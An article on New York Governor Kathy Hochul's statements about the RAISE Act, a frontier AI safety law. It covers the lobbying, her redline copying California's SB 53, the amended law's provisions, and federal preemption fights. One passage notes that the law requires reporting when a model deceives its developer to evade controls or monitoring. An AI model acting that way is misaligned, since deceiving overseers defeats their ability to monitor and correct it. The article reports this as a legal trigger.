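# Kathy Hochul's public statements on the RAISE Act and frontier AI safety

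## The RAISE Act and what Hochul said before signing it

Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, has been governor of New York since 2021. On 19 December 2025 she signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which made New York the second US state, after California, with a safety law for the most advanced AI models. The legislature had passed a stricter bill in June, and she signed only after its sponsors agreed to extensive changes. In the six months before she signed it, Hochul herself said little about the bill. Most of the evidence for what she wanted comes from a draft her office sent to the legislature in December and from people who described the talks to reporters anonymously.

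### What the legislature passed

Frontier models are the most advanced general-purpose AI models of their day, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. The bill counted a model as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in computing, according to the wording quoted in *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong. Its requirements applied to companies that had trained at least one such model and had spent more than $100 million on training computation.

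The sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores of Manhattan and State Senator Andrew Gounardes of Brooklyn, were concerned about catastrophes, including "devastating cyberattacks", bioweapons and severe financial crimes, according to their statement on the New York State Senate website. The bill used the term "critical harm", which WXXI News explained in *NY lawmakers want to avoid 'critical harm' by AI* (2025) as an incident that a developer's model "caused or materially enabled" and that killed or injured at least 100 people or did more than $1 billion in damage.

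Developers would have had to write a safety plan before releasing a model, publish it and follow it. They would have had to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, including cases where a model acted without a user's request in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. They could not have released a model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Bores defended this last rule by pointing to the tobacco companies, which knew before anyone else that cigarettes cause cancer and kept selling them. The state attorney general could have sought fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, or asked a court to block a release.

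WXXI News also reported an outdated requirement for outside reviewers to check the safety plans. Lawmakers had dropped it before the final vote, along with protection for employees who flag risks, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*. So the bill that reached Hochul was already milder than the one Bores and Gounardes had introduced.

The Senate passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, nearly unanimously according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. In the Assembly, all 95 Democrats who voted were in favour, and Republicans split 24 to 22.

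### How a New York governor can change a bill

Besides signing or vetoing a bill, a New York governor can negotiate chapter amendments, in which she signs the bill as passed and the legislature promises to pass a second bill with the changes both sides have agreed on. Her office starts the negotiation with a redline, a copy of the bill marked with the deletions and additions it wants. If the legislature refuses, it risks a veto, which it was unlikely to be able to override in 2025. An override takes a two-thirds majority, and *New York Note* (2025), from the law firm Cozen O'Connor, noted that the Democrats no longer held one in the Senate.

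Hochul regularly uses this procedure to win concessions "in lieu of issuing outright vetoes", according to a 2025 column in the New York Law Journal. It is less clear how often she does so. *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, cites two figures for the share of bills she has amended: one in seven, from the news site New York Focus in early 2024, and one in three, from Bores in late 2025.

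The timetable also favours the governor. She has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill once the legislature delivers it, and by custom the legislature waits until she asks for it. Lawmakers passed 856 bills in the 2025 session, and governors commonly leave the contentious ones until the end of the year. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June but did not formally deliver it to Hochul until 9 December.

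### June to November 2025: few words from the governor

Hochul's closest statement to the bill's passage came eight days before it, at a conference in New York on 4 June, in an interview that covered topics from AI's effect on jobs to children's safety online. According to Axios (2025), which hosted the event, she called herself the state's "first mom governor" and said she wanted to protect children but "not unnecessarily constrain what AI is all about". She did not mention the RAISE Act in the exchanges that Axios published. She attacked a proposal in Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, and wrote to the leaders of the US Senate opposing it around the time of the vote in Albany. By then she had supported both AI development and regulation. She had championed Empire AI, a public-private computing consortium at the University at Buffalo, and approved rules for AI companions,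 the chatbots that offer people emotional support.

Avi Small, a spokesperson for Hochul, gave reporters the stock answer that the governor would review the bill. On 23 June, Bloomberg Government's *Hochul urged to veto AI and social media bills* (2025) reported that she might sign this and other technology bills in exchange for changes to them, which could help her avoid a conflict with business, civil rights groups or legislators.

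There are hardly any statements from Hochul herself between then and December. The LessWrong post quotes two remarks, both secondhand. In August she spoke of "seeking a balance" on the RAISE Act. In September she said that "it's hard when one state has a set of rules, another state does", and immediately added that many companies "should be adopting these internal controls themselves". The post does not include the question she was answering, but taken at face value, the September remark is the first sign that differences between state laws bothered her. The first state law on frontier AI safety was enacted the same month.

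That law was California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September. Like the RAISE Act, it requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but it does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. Bores and Gounardes treated it as a point in their favour, saying in a statement the same day that it had shown safeguards to be "both necessary and possible" (Gounardes and Bores, 2025, *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores*). It also gave the bill's opponents a convenient alternative, since Hochul could now sign an AI safety law without signing the one Bores and Gounardes had sponsored.

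By early October, people close to the process had told the AI news site Transformer that an outright veto was unlikely but that industry pressure could weaken the bill (*An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*). They expected talks with the governor to begin in earnest within weeks. In a video on 2 December, Bores said he too expected talks on chapter amendments soon.

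### Lobbying, advertising and fundraisers

The technology industry had been lobbying Hochul since June. NetChoice, a trade association, asked her to veto the bill, arguing that it would add to a patchwork of state rules, punish developers for what criminals do with their products, and compel speech in violation of the First Amendment. Chamber of Progress, another trade group, also wanted a veto. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed the bill in June and argued for rules on particular uses of AI, such as decisions about health care. By the autumn its president, Julie Samuels, was asking for a New York law similar to SB 53.

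Transformer found that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in New York in 2025. The group had also spent over $100,000 since June on digital ads against the RAISE Act and other state bills. Its Google ads on the RAISE Act alone appeared more than six million times, and some of its Facebook ads included a form letter for viewers to send to the governor's office. Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that the campaign's message was essentially that the act "will destroy rainbows, and cookies and chocolate".

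The best-funded opponent was Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend without limit) with $100 million in pledges. Its funders included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In the second week of December, the group released an advertisement against Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan, saying that the RAISE Act "creates a chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". Because the primary was still many months away, the journalist Issie Lapowsky suggested in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that the group may have wanted to reach Hochul as well as Bores's voters. Hochul faced her own election in 2026.

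The bill's supporters had less money than its opponents, but they included unions, some startups and investors, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. A Beacon Research poll found 84% of New Yorkers in favour. On 12 December, more than a hundred people signed a letter organised by the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project (2025), urging Hochul to sign the bill "as passed by the New York State Legislature". Some of them had lost children to what they described as the harms of chatbots and social media. Mary Rodee, one of the best-known parents associated with the organisers, lost her teenage son to suicide in 2021 after an online extortion scam. The letter overstated the bill's scope by giving a model that encourages self-harm in minors as an example of what developers would have to hold back. The ban applied only to critical harm, which had a threshold of 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

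Both camps raised money for the governor's campaign. Bores held a fundraiser in October that brought in $250,000. On the other side, David Dayen, executive editor of the American Prospect, reported that Tech:NYC and the venture capitalist Ron Conway had held fundraisers for her in the weeks before the redline. Conway was a backer of Leading the Future and had signed Aarons, Blau and colleagues' letter, *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation*. Dayen did not say how much either event raised.

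### December: the redline and the stalled talks

On Monday 8 December reporters asked Hochul about AI regulation, and her answer is the fullest statement she made herself before the signing. WSHU's *Gov. Kathy Hochul wants to soften New York's AI bill* quotes her as saying "We are an AI supportive state" and that New York had "a lot of ideas on how we want to manage this". Most of her answer was about the federal government. She said it would be "devastating" for it to take away the states' power "to protect our citizens", and added that protection "should come from them". President Trump was then promising an executive order against state AI laws, which he signed three days later, and WSHU reported that she acknowledged the order as a factor in her decision. In the quoted remarks she did not mention SB 53 or say which parts of the bill she wanted to change.

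Her office sent the redline to the legislature the next day. It replaced the entire text of the RAISE Act with language taken almost word for word from SB 53. The changes removed the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, lowered the maximum fine to $1 million, and limited the main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Hochul did not announce her proposed changes to the bill. Lapowsky broke the story in Transformer, relying on two people who had reviewed the document. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* and Dayen's article in the American Prospect followed, also citing unnamed sources. But Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) reported directly from the proposed changes, as did City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations*, which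 had obtained the draft chapter amendment. What her office proposed is therefore well established, but its reasons and how far she was willing to compromise are not.

Her spokespeople left those questions open. Kristin Devoe declined to discuss the details with Transformer. She then gave several outlets the same statement, which said that New York was "leading with common-sense laws" in the absence of federal leadership, that its approach "should be a model for the nation", and that Hochul "remains committed to advancing AI responsibly as she reviews the legislation". Another spokesperson, Kassandra White, repeated the sentence about advancing AI responsibly when WSHU asked the following week. That sentence was equally consistent with signing, vetoing or rewriting the bill. It came from Hochul's press office, though people often quote it as her own view.

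The unnamed sources were much blunter. One told Lapowsky that the governor's message to lawmakers was "Take it or leave it", and another saw little difference between signing the rewritten bill and vetoing the original. City & State's three sources described a stalemate in which legislative leaders would not accept a straight copy of California's law and hardly any discussion of a compromise had followed the redline. They said a veto looked likely if the redline was her final offer. The sponsors had always regarded SB 53 as a minimum for other states to build on. There was also little time, as most accounts gave 19 December as her deadline, though Lapowsky put it at the 20th.

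Critics concluded that Hochul had given in to the industry. Dayen wrote that after taking money from both sides "she appears to have sided with the tech interests", and his sources suggested that she had let the bill sit for months to raise as much as she could from each. Bores blamed pressure from Big Tech, according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*. One of Lapowsky's sources had a "gut reaction" that the super PAC had scared Hochul. Devoe rejected the charge about money, saying that "Campaign donations have no impact on government decisions" and that the governor judged every bill on its merits.

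The critics' best evidence is the redline, which gave Samuels and other lobbyists the California text they had publicly asked for. The fundraisers are weaker evidence, because the bill's own sponsor held one of them and the redline went against him. Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's and that the redline did not reflect those preferences, so the local lobby does not seem to have simply dictated it. Hochul's September remark about states with different rules also suggests that she may have wanted a single standard for reasons of her own, although industry groups had been making that argument to her since June. Money or fear of the super PAC could still have influenced her, but the claim about her motives rests on timing and on the guesses of people who were losing the negotiation.

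The stalemate ended in the week of 15 December. Axios reported in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) that Hochul kept the California text as the base, and the sponsors won back some of what the redline had removed, including stronger rules on reporting critical safety incidents.

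## What she said at the signing: a shared standard with California

Hochul gave her reasons for signing the RAISE Act in a press release and an approval memorandum, both dated 19 December 2025. In her statement in the release, she praised the law both for leading the nation and for matching California's. In the memorandum, which New York governors use to explain why they are signing a bill, she criticised the bill the legislature had passed and set out changes she had agreed with lawmakers.

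### The press release and the memorandum

*New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, quotes the central part of Hochul's statement. She said that New York was "once again leading the nation", this time with sound rules to keep the most advanced models safe. She said the law "builds on California's recently adopted framework" and creates "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", and ended with a complaint about the federal government. Her office also called the law nation-leading, according to John Eden, writing for the law firm Burgher Gray. The bill's sponsors used the same adjective that day in their own release, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025).

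The memorandum is less celebratory. The lawyers Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, quoted her main objection, which was that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She had therefore agreed "certain clarifications" with the legislature. A longer extract appears in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, an article from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, and it lists four changes:

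- Developers would publish AI frameworks "with standardized criteria".
- They would report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred.
- If an unconnected party had modified the model, the developer could describe the limits of its own knowledge in the report.
- A new state office would receive the reports.

The chapter amendment that followed did more than make "clarifications". Senator Gounardes introduced it as Senate Bill 8828 on 8 January 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. It repealed the entire June text and replaced it with a new article, effective 1 January 2027. In the passages the lawyers quoted, she did not mention that the state would lose the power to stop a dangerous release, that the maximum fines would fall by 90%, or that the main duties would now depend on a company's revenue.

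Two of the four changes were also less new than she made them sound. The June bill already required developers to publish a safety plan and to report incidents within 72 hours. Hochul's redline had proposed 15 days, and the sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline, which the memorandum lists as a clarification of the bill. The final text is a little stricter on reporting than she described, because the 72 hours can also start when a developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. The clause about modified models does not appear in Senate Bill 8828.

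Her complaint about specificity has some basis. The June bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required "appropriate safeguards" against an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm but defined neither phrase. The amended law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must cover, from the security of unreleased models to the use of outside testers, but sets no standard for any of them. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) explains that developers choose their own methods and must then do what they have promised. The June bill was more specific in at least one respect, because it required developers to keep records of their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, which the amended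 law does not.

Vagueness is a reason to rewrite the bill, but it does not explain why Hochul chose California's wording. Phillips-Robins and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace wrote in February 2026 that she had not publicly explained the shift. They thought the California approach probably seemed less vulnerable to an industry backlash. The closest Hochul came to giving a reason was the phrase "unified benchmark" in the press release.

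### Four versions of the law

The table compares the June bill and the amended law with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the redline. The redline's terms come from Lapowsky, Dayen and City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

| | June 2025 bill | Redline | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on training computation | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Same as redline | Same as redline |
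| Ban on unreasonably dangerous releases | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | Learning of a safety incident, or reasonable belief in one | An incident that has definitely occurred | Discovery of a critical safety incident | Determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or reasonable belief in one |
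| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who receives reports | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | Not reported | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

New York seems to have gone back to the June bill's deadline, but the amended law applies it to fewer events. Under the June bill, a "safety incident" included the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Under SB 53 and the amended law, a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If thieves copied a model that could help them build a biological weapon, the June bill would have required the company to tell the state within three days, but the amended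 law would not require a report for the theft alone.

Developers must report one kind of critical safety incident even if no one is hurt. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lapowsky reported that the redline required disclosure only after harm had occurred. If the redline copied this clause from SB 53, as seems likely, this was slightly too harsh.

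California's text was stricter than the June bill on some points. It counts a risk as catastrophic if more than 50 people could die or suffer serious injury in a single incident, compared with 100 in the June bill. It also requires all developers, even small ones, to publish a short report on each new frontier model, and large developers to regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York adopted all of these provisions.

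The amended law also has several provisions that SB 53 lacks. A large developer's framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each risk, while SB 53 requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. Before operating a frontier model in New York, a large developer must file a statement of its owners and contacts with the new office. It must renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day. The office, which Phillips-Robins and Singer identify as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT), can also write regulations and consider new reporting requirements. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that California's agency has no such broad power.

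California's SB 53 includes whistleblower protections that the RAISE Act lacks. It forbids frontier developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to give those employees an anonymous way to report. Phillips-Robins and Singer suggest that New York's general whistleblower law may already cover such cases. The June bill also lacked these protections, so the gap is not simply Hochul's doing.

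### Two hypothetical developers

Suppose that a start-up has revenue of $20 million a year and spends $150 million on computation for a single training run of more than 10^26 operations. Under the June bill it would have been a "large developer" with every duty in the act, and a first violation could have cost it half a year's revenue. (If it had spread the $150 million over several smaller runs, none of them costing more than $100 million, the bill would not have applied.)

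Under the amended law the same start-up is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish a report on its model that includes facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, and it must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. But it does not have to write a safety framework or publish the results of any risk assessment. The act also sets no fine if it neglects its duties, because the attorney general can seek penalties only from large frontier developers. The outcome in California is the same, except that the deadline for reporting incidents is 15 days. Both states add the revenue of affiliated companies to the developer's own, so a laboratory controlled by a large technology company could not avoid the rules for large developers by having little revenue itself.

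The sponsors had wanted to avoid this result. City & State noted that many AI developers raise millions or billions from investors while earning little, and that Chinese companies generally have lower revenues as well. The June bill also covered models trained on the output of a larger frontier model, a technique known as distillation, if the computation cost more than $5 million. Lapowsky reported that this clause was meant to reach companies like China's DeepSeek. The redline left it out, and the final law did not restore it.

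California's legislators said they treated smaller firms more leniently to avoid burdening companies "behind the frontier". That rationale does not fit a start-up that can afford a $150 million training run. The legislators also conceded that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks, which might require further legislation. New York copied most of California's legislative findings but left out both the rationale and the concession.

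In the second case, a developer with $5 billion in revenue finds, before releasing a new model, that the model gives expert-level help with making a chemical weapon and that its safeguards do not reliably prevent this. The June bill would have barred the company from releasing the model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the attorney general could have asked a court to stop the release. The failed test alone would not have proved a violation, since the company could have argued that the remaining risk was reasonable.

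Under the amended law, the company may release the model. By the time it does, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and the results, though it may redact details to protect trade secrets or public safety. It does not have to file an incident report, because a bad test result alone is not a critical safety incident.

The company's own framework could still stop the release. Releasing a model with this fault violates the law only if the company promised in its framework not to do so. The company can also weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.02% of its annual revenue. Berman and Oberfield call the financial stakes "modest". California's law would lead to the same result, with the same fine.

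### Can a law match California's and lead the nation?

Hochul's two claims are compatible if New York shares California's basic rules and adds some of its own, which is roughly what happened. A company can satisfy both states by following the stricter rule wherever they differ. For example, a company that reports an incident to New York within 72 hours of discovering it can send the report to California at the same time, well within California's 15-day limit. Phillips-Robins and Singer found "overwhelming convergence" between the laws and called the differences "minor but meaningful". On their reading, developers did not yet face the heavy extra burden that supporters of federal preemption had predicted.

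The phrase "leading the nation" is harder to defend. New York acted second, and its amended law takes effect a year after California's. The law leads on the speed of reporting, fines for repeat violations and the powers of the new office. But it only matches California's on who has the main duties and whether the state can stop a release, the questions that matter most in the two cases above. Hochul's negotiators had removed the provisions that would have put it clearly ahead.

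The sponsors still made the larger claim. Gounardes told City & State that they had passed "the strongest law in the country". Some in the industry had called SB 53 a ceiling, but Bores said he and Gounardes had shown that "SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety" but a first step. Both men had good reason to present a compromise as a victory, but their claim is defensible if it means only that New York's law is stricter than California's on most points where the two differ. Berman and Oberfield disagreed, writing four days after the signing that the law "does not advance substantively further" than SB 53. They wrote this before Senate Bill 8828 appeared, and their assessment seems too dismissive of an office that can add to the rules, but it is fair on what developers must do about a dangerous model.

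The best-known criticism came from one of Lapowsky's anonymous sources, who said that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and would "suddenly become the ceiling". The source was talking about the redline, before the sponsors won anything back, so the remark does not fully apply to the final law. It fits the release ban and the revenue threshold, where New York went no further than California. New York went further on reporting and oversight, which supports Bores's answer. Lapowsky also noted that a copy of SB 53 would be largely redundant, since the big developers already had to obey the original. It would mainly let a second attorney general punish them.

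The industry liked the act's overlap with California's law. Tech:NYC (2025), which had lobbied for a law closer to SB 53, called the alignment "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy" and thanked Hochul for her leadership, though it described the act as only "largely" aligned with California's. Phillips-Robins and Singer report that many observers saw the alignment as a concession to the technology industry, and they expected few companies to lobby hard against such transparency rules. Tech:NYC's praise shows that Hochul gave the industry something it wanted, but the law may still be worthwhile, because companies can prefer one set of modest duties to two different sets and still have to carry them out.

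New York partly controls how long the benchmark stays unified. DWT notes that the Department of Financial Services has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and may seek a similar role in AI. If DIGIT uses its powers to demand more information from developers, New York will require more than California and the two standards will diverge.

Agreement between New York and California is no longer enough to give developers a single standard, because Illinois has now passed its own law. Phillips-Robins and Singer had earlier counted bills in Michigan and Utah that overlapped with SB 53, which suggested that the California model might spread. But Hochul spoke only of "the country's leading tech states", and nothing in the New York or California acts requires a third state to use the same thresholds or deadlines.

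## Her argument from federal inaction

Hochul's public case for a state law rests on a failure in Washington. Pieced together from remarks she made between December 2025 and September 2026, it has four steps:

1. The public needs protection from the dangers of AI.
2. The federal government should provide it.
3. The federal government has not done so.
4. The states must therefore act, and New York's law can be the model.

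Hochul has said the least about the danger itself. In September 2026 she called the law necessary "to ensure technological progress does not come at our own peril" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). On 8 December 2025 she said that protection for people "should come from them", meaning the federal government.

Her criticism of Washington has become harsher over time. The signing statement, which Morrison Foerster quoted, described a federal government that "lags behind, failing to implement common-sense regulations that protect the public". Her post on X the same day, which City & State reported, was more personal. "The federal government doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI," she wrote, and added, "I do." The post also contains her boldest statement of the argument's conclusion, that New York "is setting the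 national standard for strong, sensible AI regulation". Nine months later she told a news conference that President Trump's approach was an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions".

It is easy to check whether the federal government has passed a law, but harder to show that it doesn't care. Congress often fails to act because its members disagree about what to do, so the lack of a law is weak evidence of indifference. Hochul's best evidence of motive is Trump's statement, noted by Spangler, that the worst-case scenarios for AI are a "hoax". The executive order he signed in December 2025 also supports her case, because it never mentions catastrophic risk.

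### Trump's executive order

Trump signed the order on 11 December, three days after Hochul said that protection should come from Washington and eight days before she signed the RAISE Act. Its text, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and gives federal agencies several tasks:

- The attorney general had 30 days to form an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the policy.
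- The secretary of commerce had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to part of their federal broadband money.
- Other agencies had to consider withholding discretionary grants from states with such laws, unless a state signed a binding agreement not to enforce them while it received the money.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
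- The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful outputs.
- Two White House advisers had to draft a law for Congress that would override conflicting state laws. They had to leave alone state rules on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI. Frontier AI safety is not among these exceptions.

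None of this cancelled a state law, although StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) described the order as "banning states from enforcing their laws" on AI. A president can give instructions to federal agencies, but he can override a state law only on the basis of the Constitution, a treaty, an act of Congress or a regulation issued under authority from Congress. Trump's order works within this limit. Under it, the administration is to work with Congress on a national standard, and the task force is to challenge state laws in court, where government lawyers must persuade a judge that a law is unconstitutional, conflicts with existing federal regulations or is unlawful for some other reason.

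The order still created risks for New York. The RAISE Act does not regulate what models output, so the order's provisions on truthful outputs hardly affect it. But the act makes companies publish and report information, and Trump told the Commerce Department to list any state law that may compel disclosure in violation of the First Amendment. NetChoice had already made a compelled-speech argument against the June bill. An FCC standard could be a greater threat, since a valid federal regulation could displace New York's reporting rules without a new act of Congress. However, the FCC would need existing legal authority to issue one, which the order cannot supply. The FCC's deadline for starting work also does not begin to run until the Commerce Department publishes its list.

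The financial threat applies only to the remaining "non-deployment" funds in the $42.45 billion broadband programme, TechInformed reported. The law firm Alston & Bird gives workforce training and better 911 networks as examples of what those funds pay for.

On the day Hochul signed the act, Bores said that he and his allies had "defeated" Trump's attempt to stop it through executive action, according to Axios. That claim was premature, because the Justice Department did not announce the task force until 9 January 2026, and Alston & Bird thought the RAISE Act would likely be one of its targets.

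### The patchwork objection

Like Hochul, the White House and the industry's super PAC, Leading the Future, say that the country needs federal rules. She thinks states should fill the gap until those rules exist, but they say state laws are themselves harmful.

Trump argued in the order that fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups", and that some states regulate business beyond their borders. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), reports more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures and objects to restrictions that foreign competitors do not face. It quotes Trump's warning that without a single federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race".

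Leading the Future had applied this argument to New York a month earlier. In a statement carried by Newsio (2025), its leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, called the RAISE Act a clear example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would slow American progress and help China win. They were attacking the June bill, before Hochul's changes. Officially, the group wants some kind of regulation, and Vlasto said in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026) that its candidates would work for "a strong and smart national regulatory framework".

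The White House repeated its case when Hochul accused Trump of abdicating responsibility. An official told Newsday by email that conflicting state laws "would undermine American innovation" and that the "most restrictive States" should not dictate national policy. The second point came almost word for word from the fact sheet. Hochul's spokesperson said the governor "will use every tool at her disposal to keep New Yorkers safe", which does not address the objection.

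Her phrase "unified benchmark" is a better answer. Frontier developers sell the same models across the country, and a safety framework covers a model wherever its users live, so a framework written to satisfy New York and California in practice covers every state. On the day of the signing, Axios reported that the two states were setting "de facto safety rules" while Congress struggled to agree on federal ones. Tech:NYC accepted part of the argument, saying that alignment gave companies clearer expectations "in the absence of federal action".

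This answers much of the complaint about compliance costs, at least for frontier safety. The White House's figure of 1,000 counts bills on all AI subjects, many of which will never become law. States are legislating on a wide range of these subjects, including children's use of chatbots and employers' use of AI, according to the Associated Press report *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026). But a company's difficulties with different employment rules are not a reason to strike down two similar laws on catastrophic risk. The concern for start-ups also has little force against the amended RAISE Act, which exempts developers with low revenue from its main duties.

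The argument about China is harder to answer by matching laws, since two identical laws still impose duties. It is an objection to regulation in general, and would also apply to a federal law with the same duties. New York's revenue threshold does support the White House's argument in one respect, because a Chinese developer with low revenue is exempt from most of the act while its large American rivals are not.

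Hochul's reply strengthens the complaint that two states are dictating national policy. If New York and California are setting rules for the whole country, voters in the other 48 states had no say in them. On X, she claimed to be "setting the national standard", which is what the White House objects to. She can defend this as a stopgap, but only while Washington fails to act.

### What Washington has done since

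Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI safety, so the complaint in Hochul's signing statement still holds a year later. But members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). That summer, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran proposed requiring developers to be able to shut their systems down.

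Two other proposals would affect the RAISE Act directly. In June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported. That wording would probably cover most of the RAISE Act. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and a coalition of state lawmakers urged Congress to reject it. As of mid-November, its sponsors had not formally introduced it.

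The Senate's plan is more ambitious. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, has been negotiating it with Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises the terms, which Reuters learned from two Senate aides and two other people. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

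On these terms, the federal government could stop a dangerous release, a power that Hochul's redline removed from New York's bill. If the Senate plan became law in this form, she could no longer argue that New York had to act because Washington would not. She would have to choose between her view that protection should come from the federal government and her defence of the states' power to provide it. She has not yet said what federal protection, if any, she would accept in exchange for New York's law.

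The talks also make it harder to accuse the federal government as a whole of "abdication". Reuters reported on them ten days before Hochul used the word, so leading senators of both parties were already working on the kind of protection she wanted. The charge is easier to defend as a criticism of Trump's approach, which was her target, because most of the known federal action under his order has been directed at state laws rather than the risks of frontier models.

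Even that campaign has moved slowly. The Commerce Department's list of onerous laws was due on 11 March 2026. It had not appeared when the Justice Department joined its first case in late April, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. In that case, Elon Musk's company xAI had sued to block a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination". Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted that this is the only state AI law Trump's order singles out. The law firm Proskauer believed the Justice Department's move was the first federal attempt since the order to have a state AI law struck down. Colorado later repealed the law, but a federal proposal in July still singled it out, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

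The Colorado case offers little guidance on how a suit against New York would go. The Justice Department argued that Colorado's law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes by race and sex while permitting some discrimination meant to promote diversity. The RAISE Act contains no similar provisions, so government lawyers would need another theory, such as compelled speech or interference with interstate commerce.

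The federal government does not appear to have sued over the act. StateScoop mentioned no federal suit on 18 November 2026, when it reported that New York's attorney general was forming a unit to enforce the act from 1 January. The state had also opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The Justice Department may be waiting for the act to take effect, though in Colorado it intervened two months before the law's planned start date.

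## Safety and innovation together, and her harder tone in 2026

Hochul also claims that New York can protect people from AI while promoting the technology. She has called New York "an AI supportive state", and the release on the signing mentioned both AI's benefits and its "serious risks". The modest version of her claim is that sensible rules need not hold AI back. A bolder version is that the two goals support each other, for example because public spending on AI research also pays for scientists who can check what companies say about their models. Hochul has argued for both, but in 2026 she began to talk much more about AI's dangers.

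### Empire AI and the language of balance

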